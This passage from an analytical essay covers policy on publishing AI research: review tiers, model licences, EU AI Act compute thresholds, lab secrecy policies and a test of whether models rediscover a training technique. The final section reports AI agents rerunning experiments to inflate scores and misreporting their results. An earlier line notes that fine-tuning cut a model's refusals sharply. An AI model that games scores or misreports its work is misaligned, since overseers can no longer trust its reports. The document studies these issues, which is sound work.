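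Their tiers would treat commercial secrecy more strictly than current practice does. The controlled tier is for material that would be risky to publish, and wanting to sell the code doesn't qualify. Lei and colleagues would have had to publish their code or accept a weaker claim. That seems too harsh in their case, because they printed enough detail for another team to attempt the same edit for a few dollars. If an independent team succeeded, its result would be better evidence than a panel's approval.

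Edited models are also easier to review confidentially. A reviewer needs only the adapter, the public base model and a suitable graphics processor, and can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. Under the proposal, one suitable expert can replace the full panel if the secret material has nothing to do with weapons, hacking, deception or systemic risk. That would be enough for most edited models that a team had good reason to withhold.

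### Objections to the three tiers

One objection is that the most important tests are too dangerous to disclose. The Oxford team replies that only the public tier requires publication, and that doctors and security researchers already review sensitive material in small, trusted groups. This reply holds as long as suitable reviewers exist, but a limit of five papers a year suggests there are few of them.

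Companies might also stop submitting papers, since they can announce safety results on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the credibility of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even in confidence. But that happens only if the company submits the paper. University researchers can't stop submitting as easily, because their careers depend on conference papers. The rules might therefore have less influence on the companies they were written for than on academics who edit small models.

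Reviewers could also leak the material or be too close to the companies they judge. The proposal excludes anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years or shared funding ties with their organisation in the past two. It also requires a record of who opens each file and bans local copies. The exclusions shrink an already small pool of experts, and the ban on copies would be hard to enforce for an adapter short enough to write down by hand.

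Critics could add that a laboratory test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. The Oxford team agrees, and wants authors to state the limits of each test so that readers can see the gap. The gap is wider for published weights, because recipients can change the model again, and statements about the tested version don't cover the versions they make.

### Licence terms that pass to the edited model

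After publishing an edited model, its makers usually still have obligations to the base model's developer. Seth and colleagues note that models exported from SafeTune inherit the licences of their base models. The team used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, whose licence terms are quite different.

Meta's licences for recent Llama models require anyone who distributes an edited version to include the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Users must also avoid the uses Meta forbids. Google's terms for Gemma 3 require distributors to mark the files they changed and bind recipients to Google's restrictions through an enforceable agreement. Qwen3 is licensed under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that requires distributors to keep the notices and mark changed files but does not restrict how people use the model.

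An editor can usually add restrictions but can't remove the ones that came with the base model. A ban on harmful uses can therefore still formally apply to a Llama model after several rounds of editing, but in practice the ban depends on each editor naming the model they started from. Sun and colleagues warn that people may redistribute edited models without clear provenance. The UK AI Security Institute describes methods for detecting a model's ancestry, and thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution sites to adopt them.

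### What Hugging Face removes or restricts

The hosting site can act faster than a court. Hugging Face can label a model as unsuitable for some audiences, require users to request access, disable downloads or delete the model. Its rules forbid, for example, malicious software and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown.

Hugging Face used these powers on an edited model in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist abuse. Hugging Face first restricted access to the result, GPT-4chan, and then disabled downloads.

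Such decisions are the exception. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to CFG, far too many for its staff to test each one, so it depends heavily on other people to report problems. 404 Media found models of real people there, which shows that having a rule on consent doesn't ensure that uploaders follow it. Hugging Face also hosts many models without safeguards, which suggests that it doesn't consider the removal of safeguards sufficient reason to delete a model.

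### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), if a team uploads its model to someone else's website, the team is the provider, not the website. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a university group may fall outside the definition.

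Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026 they can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

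These duties would be a heavy burden for everyone who fine-tunes a model. The European Commission therefore treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. As a guide, it compares amounts of computation:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

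Take a model with 12 billion weights, trained on 12 trillion tokens. The guidelines estimate training at about six operations per weight per token:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

The line is a third of that, or about 2.9 × 10²³. Now suppose a team edits the model for 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, and the guidelines' own examples assume that training uses half of this:

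12 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

The edit falls short of the line by a factor of about 13,500. Crossing it would take the team roughly 160,000 hours on the same chip, which would cost about $650,000 at the $4 an hour that Lei and colleagues paid.

Developers do not always publish how much computation they used. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that figure instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original counts as a model with systemic risk. The 12-hour edit used less than 1/1,500 of the smaller threshold.

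When the European Commission calculates a model's total computation, it includes the training of any models merged to make it. If the same rule applied to modifications, someone who averaged two similar public models could exceed the computation threshold after a few minutes' work on an ordinary computer.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the base model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The AI Office has since published further answers, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under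 AI Act* reports that duties may also depend on how much control someone has over how the modified system operates.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they can lose this exemption if they use the intermediate options discussed above. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions and identity checks that don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. It does not accept licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require very large companies to ask for separate permission. SafeTune's licence would not qualify because it bans commercial use. A team can restrict who gets its model and keep the exemption only if everyone it admits may redistribute the model, which makes the restriction much less effective.

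Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies never release. The guidelines give the example of a model used internally for work essential to a service for customers. The one-third test would still protect a company that makes only small edits.

Computation is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's behaviour. In the SafeTune study, a model's refusals fell from 78.1% to 13.6% after one short round of ordinary fine-tuning, which took far less than a third of the computation used in its original training. The Commission's broader test, a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, could in principle cover an edit like this. But a model with 3 billion weights is unlikely to pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the Commission has told developers that most fine-tuning will bring them no new obligations.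 The Act therefore gives the editor no duties as a provider for nearly all research edits, and the original developer is responsible only for the original model. If someone uses the edited version to cause harm, any claim against the researchers would have to rest on other law.

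## Should methods that make models more capable be published?

Gates, licences and the EU's duties for providers all apply to a particular model, but people can use a method on many models, including later and stronger ones. A method can also spread without a file, and nobody can withdraw it once readers have understood it. Its inventors therefore have even less control over how it is used than researchers who upload one edited model have over that model.

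### From one task to AI development in general

Methods vary widely in how many capabilities they improve. Lei and colleagues' method for choosing layers improved one small model's performance on number theory but had little effect on counting and probability. A technique that makes training cheaper could improve almost anything a model learns to do.

The AI company Prime Intellect tests whether AI agents can find techniques of this second kind. The agents receive a program that trains a language model with 124 million weights, and they try to reach a fixed level of error in fewer training steps. Their starting version needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record that anyone has claimed in this public contest is 2,600:

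(3,290 − 2,600) ÷ 3,290 ≈ 21% fewer steps

If the same saving applied to a $100 million training run, and each step cost as much as before, the developer would have $21 million left to spend on a stronger model. It may well not apply, because many techniques that help small models do not help large ones.

Kapoor and colleagues' six steps start by naming a threat, so it is hard to use them to assess general techniques such as cheaper training, which has no particular attacker or victim. People who want to withhold such techniques mostly worry that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. They often refer to AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They distinguish "capabilities" research, which makes models more able, from "alignment" research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.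 A single result can contribute to both, so most of the argument has been about what safety researchers should publish.

### MIRI's decision to keep research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, decided in 2018 to make its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares (2018) explained why in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

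MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts, and Soares thought it very hard to predict what they would lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on every result. It shows how large an error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a result like this would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats on its own but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it might take years to tell which kind MIRI had found.

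The other main reason was that some researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. Soares also thought that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did little to help them.

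Soares expected substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money and would get less outside criticism, and that other people working on the same problems would progress more slowly.

The loss of criticism is the most serious of these, because it also makes the policy hard to judge. The evidence that secrecy sped up the work came from the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders couldn't compare the results. A closed group can also spend years on a mistake that an outsider would have noticed quickly. Soares conceded that the case for secrecy is also weaker if AGI is close and will come from existing techniques, because new basic concepts would then have little time to influence how people build it.

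### Conjecture's secret, private and public projects

Connor Leahy decided as a student not to publish a copy of GPT-2, and later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gave staff rules on secrecy. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading, but the company used the term only for information that would bring AGI sooner.

Every project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one with named groups, such as another laboratory. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the default answer is yes. Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation like the one for leaks of gated models. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, then

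chance that 30 people all keep them = p³⁰

This is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95% and only 4% if p is 90%.

Conjecture's policy gives five examples of likely infohazards. Three are code, a technique or a theory that makes training faster. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses a published technique for faster training, or merely that it is interested in one, which Conjecture says draws attention to the technique. By that standard, "already publicly accessible" is a poor defence even when it is true, since a method can go unnoticed in the literature until a respected team shows that it is worth trying.

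Conjecture's rules make it much easier to restrict a project than to share it more widely. Every member and the company's infohazard coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. To make a private project public, every member must agree and the team must win a strong majority of trusted outside advisers. One member who objects can therefore keep a harmless result secret indefinitely. That is a serious loss by Conjecture's own account, since the company describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", valuable because other people can build on them. The policy also specifies who may know a secret far more precisely than how to tell whether an idea is dangerous. It leaves that judgement mostly to project leaders and the coordinator.

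### The 2023 debate on interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, looked for the attention heads behind emergent misalignment. Understanding how a model works also helps people improve it, so the decision to publish this research is less simple than it seems. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the argument about publishing flared up partly over H3, a new language-model design that some safety researchers saw as a capabilities advance that came from interpretability.

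In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) described three ways interpretability research could make models more capable. A study might directly reveal a better design, it might inspire someone else's, or its tools might help engineers test changes faster. They found little evidence of studies directly revealing better designs. As for inspiration, they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that a core motivation was Anthropic's work on "induction heads", components that help a model continue a repeated pattern.

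They didn't find this record very reassuring. Interpretability may have had few side effects only because it wasn't yet useful for anything, including safety. They also expected a small number of discoveries to account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so several harmless publications are weak evidence that the next will be harmless. They advised showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted circle first, and publishing the rest widely. A new theory of how networks store information would call for more care than another example of a known mechanism.

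In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one supporter of openness pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a publication that helps both groups a little should speed up the smaller field proportionally more. Another quoted an argument that interpretability tools, like cars or programming libraries, improve through thousands of small changes by their users. Its writer would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their own models. An academic at the University of Melbourne added that colleagues would publish something anyway, and that interpretability was better than what they would otherwise write about.

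James Payor took the opposite view there. Payor thought that researchers who seek recognition from capabilities teams will get the most recognition for the work that helps those teams most, and that people overestimate what they gain by publishing beyond a local circle.

Two of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted focused on the earlier decision of what to research. Stephen Casper wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda thought that the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish, and that newcomers worry far too much about whether to publish. This is also an objection to MIRI's and Conjecture's secrecy, since a secret project can still leak or be copied. Choosing projects carefully helps less when the results are unexpected.

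Later evidence of side effects depends on what counts as interpretability. According to another comment on the H3 case study, several teams had credited interpretability for an advance, but none of those advances had reached the most capable models or lasted as models grew. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, a post on a Stanford University site, reports that long study of models' attention mechanisms has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Its writer counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. The safety researchers in this debate would probably not have thought of withholding such analysis. A broader definition therefore strengthens the evidence of side effects, but a publication rule for safety researchers could do less about them.

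### Comparing safety gains with gains in general ability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more measurable approach in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted researchers to judge safety work by whether it improves safety relative to general ability. A method that makes a model more truthful only by making it better at everything would earn little credit, because developers will pursue general ability anyway.

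The unlearning method released with WMDP, a project of the same centre, shows how a team can report this. The method cut a model's score on hazardous biology nearly to the level of guessing and slightly lowered its general ability, so by this standard it was a good method to publish.

The comparison works better for finished techniques, such as unlearning, than for basic research, including the kind of concepts MIRI was looking for. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that knowledge of neural networks can't be divided into safe and dangerous branches, just as quantum mechanics can't be divided into reactors and bombs. On this view, an insight that helps people control a model will usually also help them strengthen it, and nobody may know which effect is larger until years after publication. A test score covers only what the method does when the team tests it.

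### Christiano's case for sharing information about capabilities

A team can also publish what models can do without publishing a way to improve them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, defended this in *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023). The post concerned ARC Evals (now METR), which was testing how well language models could act as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step. Christiano had encouraged the project from the start and wanted it to share its tasks, its results and any small improvements in how to build agents that it could not separate from those results.

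The main argument for sharing information about what models can do was that people take too few precautions when they underestimate a model. A company may protect its weights poorly because it thinks a theft would do little harm, and governments tend to act on dangers they can see. Engineers who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published tests mainly inform everybody else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

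Christiano also thought that this cost was smaller than it looked. If developers find the easy improvements to agents now, they can't find them again later, when models are more dangerous. Suppose that publishing speeds up progress by one day now, slows it by r days later, and that a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day today. Then

net gain, in today's days = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5 and v about 2, which gives a net gain of zero. With r at 0.9, the highest value he found plausible, the gain is 0.8 days. With r at zero, there is a net loss of one day. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on r and v, which nobody has measured, so Christiano described the effect of improving agents as unclear. The case for sharing rests on the value of better understanding.

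Another reason Christiano worried less about agents was that their steps are written in ordinary language, so people can follow them. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's post agreed that sharing was good overall but doubted this reason. The critic expected developers to train agents on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, in which case better agents would not necessarily be easier to follow. Developers have since used a great deal of such training.

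### How laboratories decide what to publish

Large AI companies were also becoming more guarded by 2023. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had suggested the industry might have to stop publishing openly. Anthropic had said that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. In a statement quoted in a LessWrong thread, Anthropic also says that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up progress, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

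Wasil and colleagues favoured stricter review, partly because published methods reach careless developers as well as careful ones. Even if 90% of groups are cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy a dangerous system. They recommended that laboratories set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, have researchers fill in a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before publishing, and store withheld findings in private repositories with time stamps. Scientists who give up a publication could later use the time stamps to show that they made the discovery first.

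In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources, current and former researchers, mostly described this as a way to protect the company's lead over its competitors. The fixed period supports their account, because a competitive lead fades within months but a dangerous method does not become safe on a set date. A delay can still improve safety if defenders use the time, as when a security researcher waits for a patch before publishing a flaw.

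What a company does with an unpublished finding is a better indication of its motive than the secrecy itself, which has commercial drawbacks as well as benefits. Wasil and colleagues point out that papers help laboratories attract investors and talented staff. If the company puts the technique straight into its next product, it gains an advantage and still makes AI more capable, so the secrecy slows only its rivals. A company mainly worried about the pace of AI would have to stop using the technique too, or at least limit its use. A company that withholds a method to prevent attacks would be expected to warn the people at risk.

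### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) warned that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so the companies could not fix them by correcting a program. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

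This case is closer to ordinary computer security than most AI cases are, because a remedy exists. The US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that it depends on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. But organisations have to replace the old systems one by one, which takes years. Both companies have brought forward their own deadline for doing so to the first half of 2027. Withholding the method could give other organisations time to replace their systems too.

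The statement doesn't name any affected algorithm, which makes the warning harder to act on. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that bitcoin holders, for example, can't tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued the same day with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Outside experts can't determine how serious the threat is without the details.

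Even this brief announcement helps attackers a little, because they now know that the weaknesses exist, that current AI models can find them and that they should not bother looking in NIST's new standards. Under Conjecture's policy, such hints would have counted as hazardous. But the companies could hardly have avoided them, since people won't replace a working security system without being told why.

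The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Their statement announced no pause and cited an article that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published in Fortune that week. Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but argued against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, stopping the search protects no one and leaves defenders unaware of them.

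That argument supports doing the research but doesn't settle whether to publish the methods. The companies continued the research and withheld the methods. But secrecy achieves less when others are expected to make the same discovery soon, and two companies had already found weaknesses separately within months. Withholding the methods makes most sense here as a short delay while people replace their systems.

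Someone with access to one of the models that made the discoveries might get it to repeat the work without seeing any paper. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Publishing for readers that are models

Language models are trained on published papers, so later models may learn a method that a team posts today. A person could then use the method by asking a model for help, without having read the paper. This widens the group that a written method can help, which Shevlane and Dafoe had limited to people skilled enough to understand it. Hobbhahn and Chan foresaw a related problem for safety research in 2023, when they wrote that future models might be trained on descriptions of how researchers test them, and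 that no filter on the training data would be completely reliable.

How much a model gains from having learned a method is a question for experiment. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that bears on it. The group chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with SDPO's:

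share of the gain = (model's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

While the group was finishing the study, developers released two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI also gave them the task, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | What happened |
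|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count; 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement, though its write-up claimed one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorised | The highest score, from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but below the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorised | Tried SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and fell short |
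| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Still below the original |

Without the paper, the two models did not come close to rediscovering SDPO, and Sol's small gain seems to have come from known methods. Withholding SDPO would have kept it from these models, at least at this budget. Knowing about it helped them, but not enough to match the original researchers. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. If so, working code and exact settings may still help a model a good deal, even when it already has the description.

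The comparison between the two pairs of models is weak evidence for the effect of publication, because the newer models differ in more than their training data and may simply be better at research. Epoch AI also inferred from the models' behaviour what they had memorised. For example, Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned the technique in its account of the work. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is fairer, since the model is the same. But the whole study covers one technique, which Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. The comparison also leaves out the many ideas human researchers have that fail.

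The models' own reports were unreliable too. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. This gaming of scores appeared in agents that were still far from matching human researchers, whereas Christiano thought in 2023 that agents might become as useful as people before it became serious. Someone who can rerun the experiment therefore needs to check a model's claim to have reproduced a published method or found a new one.

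These results could become outdated quickly. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. If models learn to carry out published ideas reliably, a written method will be nearly as useful to a recipient as the code. If they also learn to find such methods unaided, withholding the paper will protect much less, and controlling who can use the strongest models will matter more.
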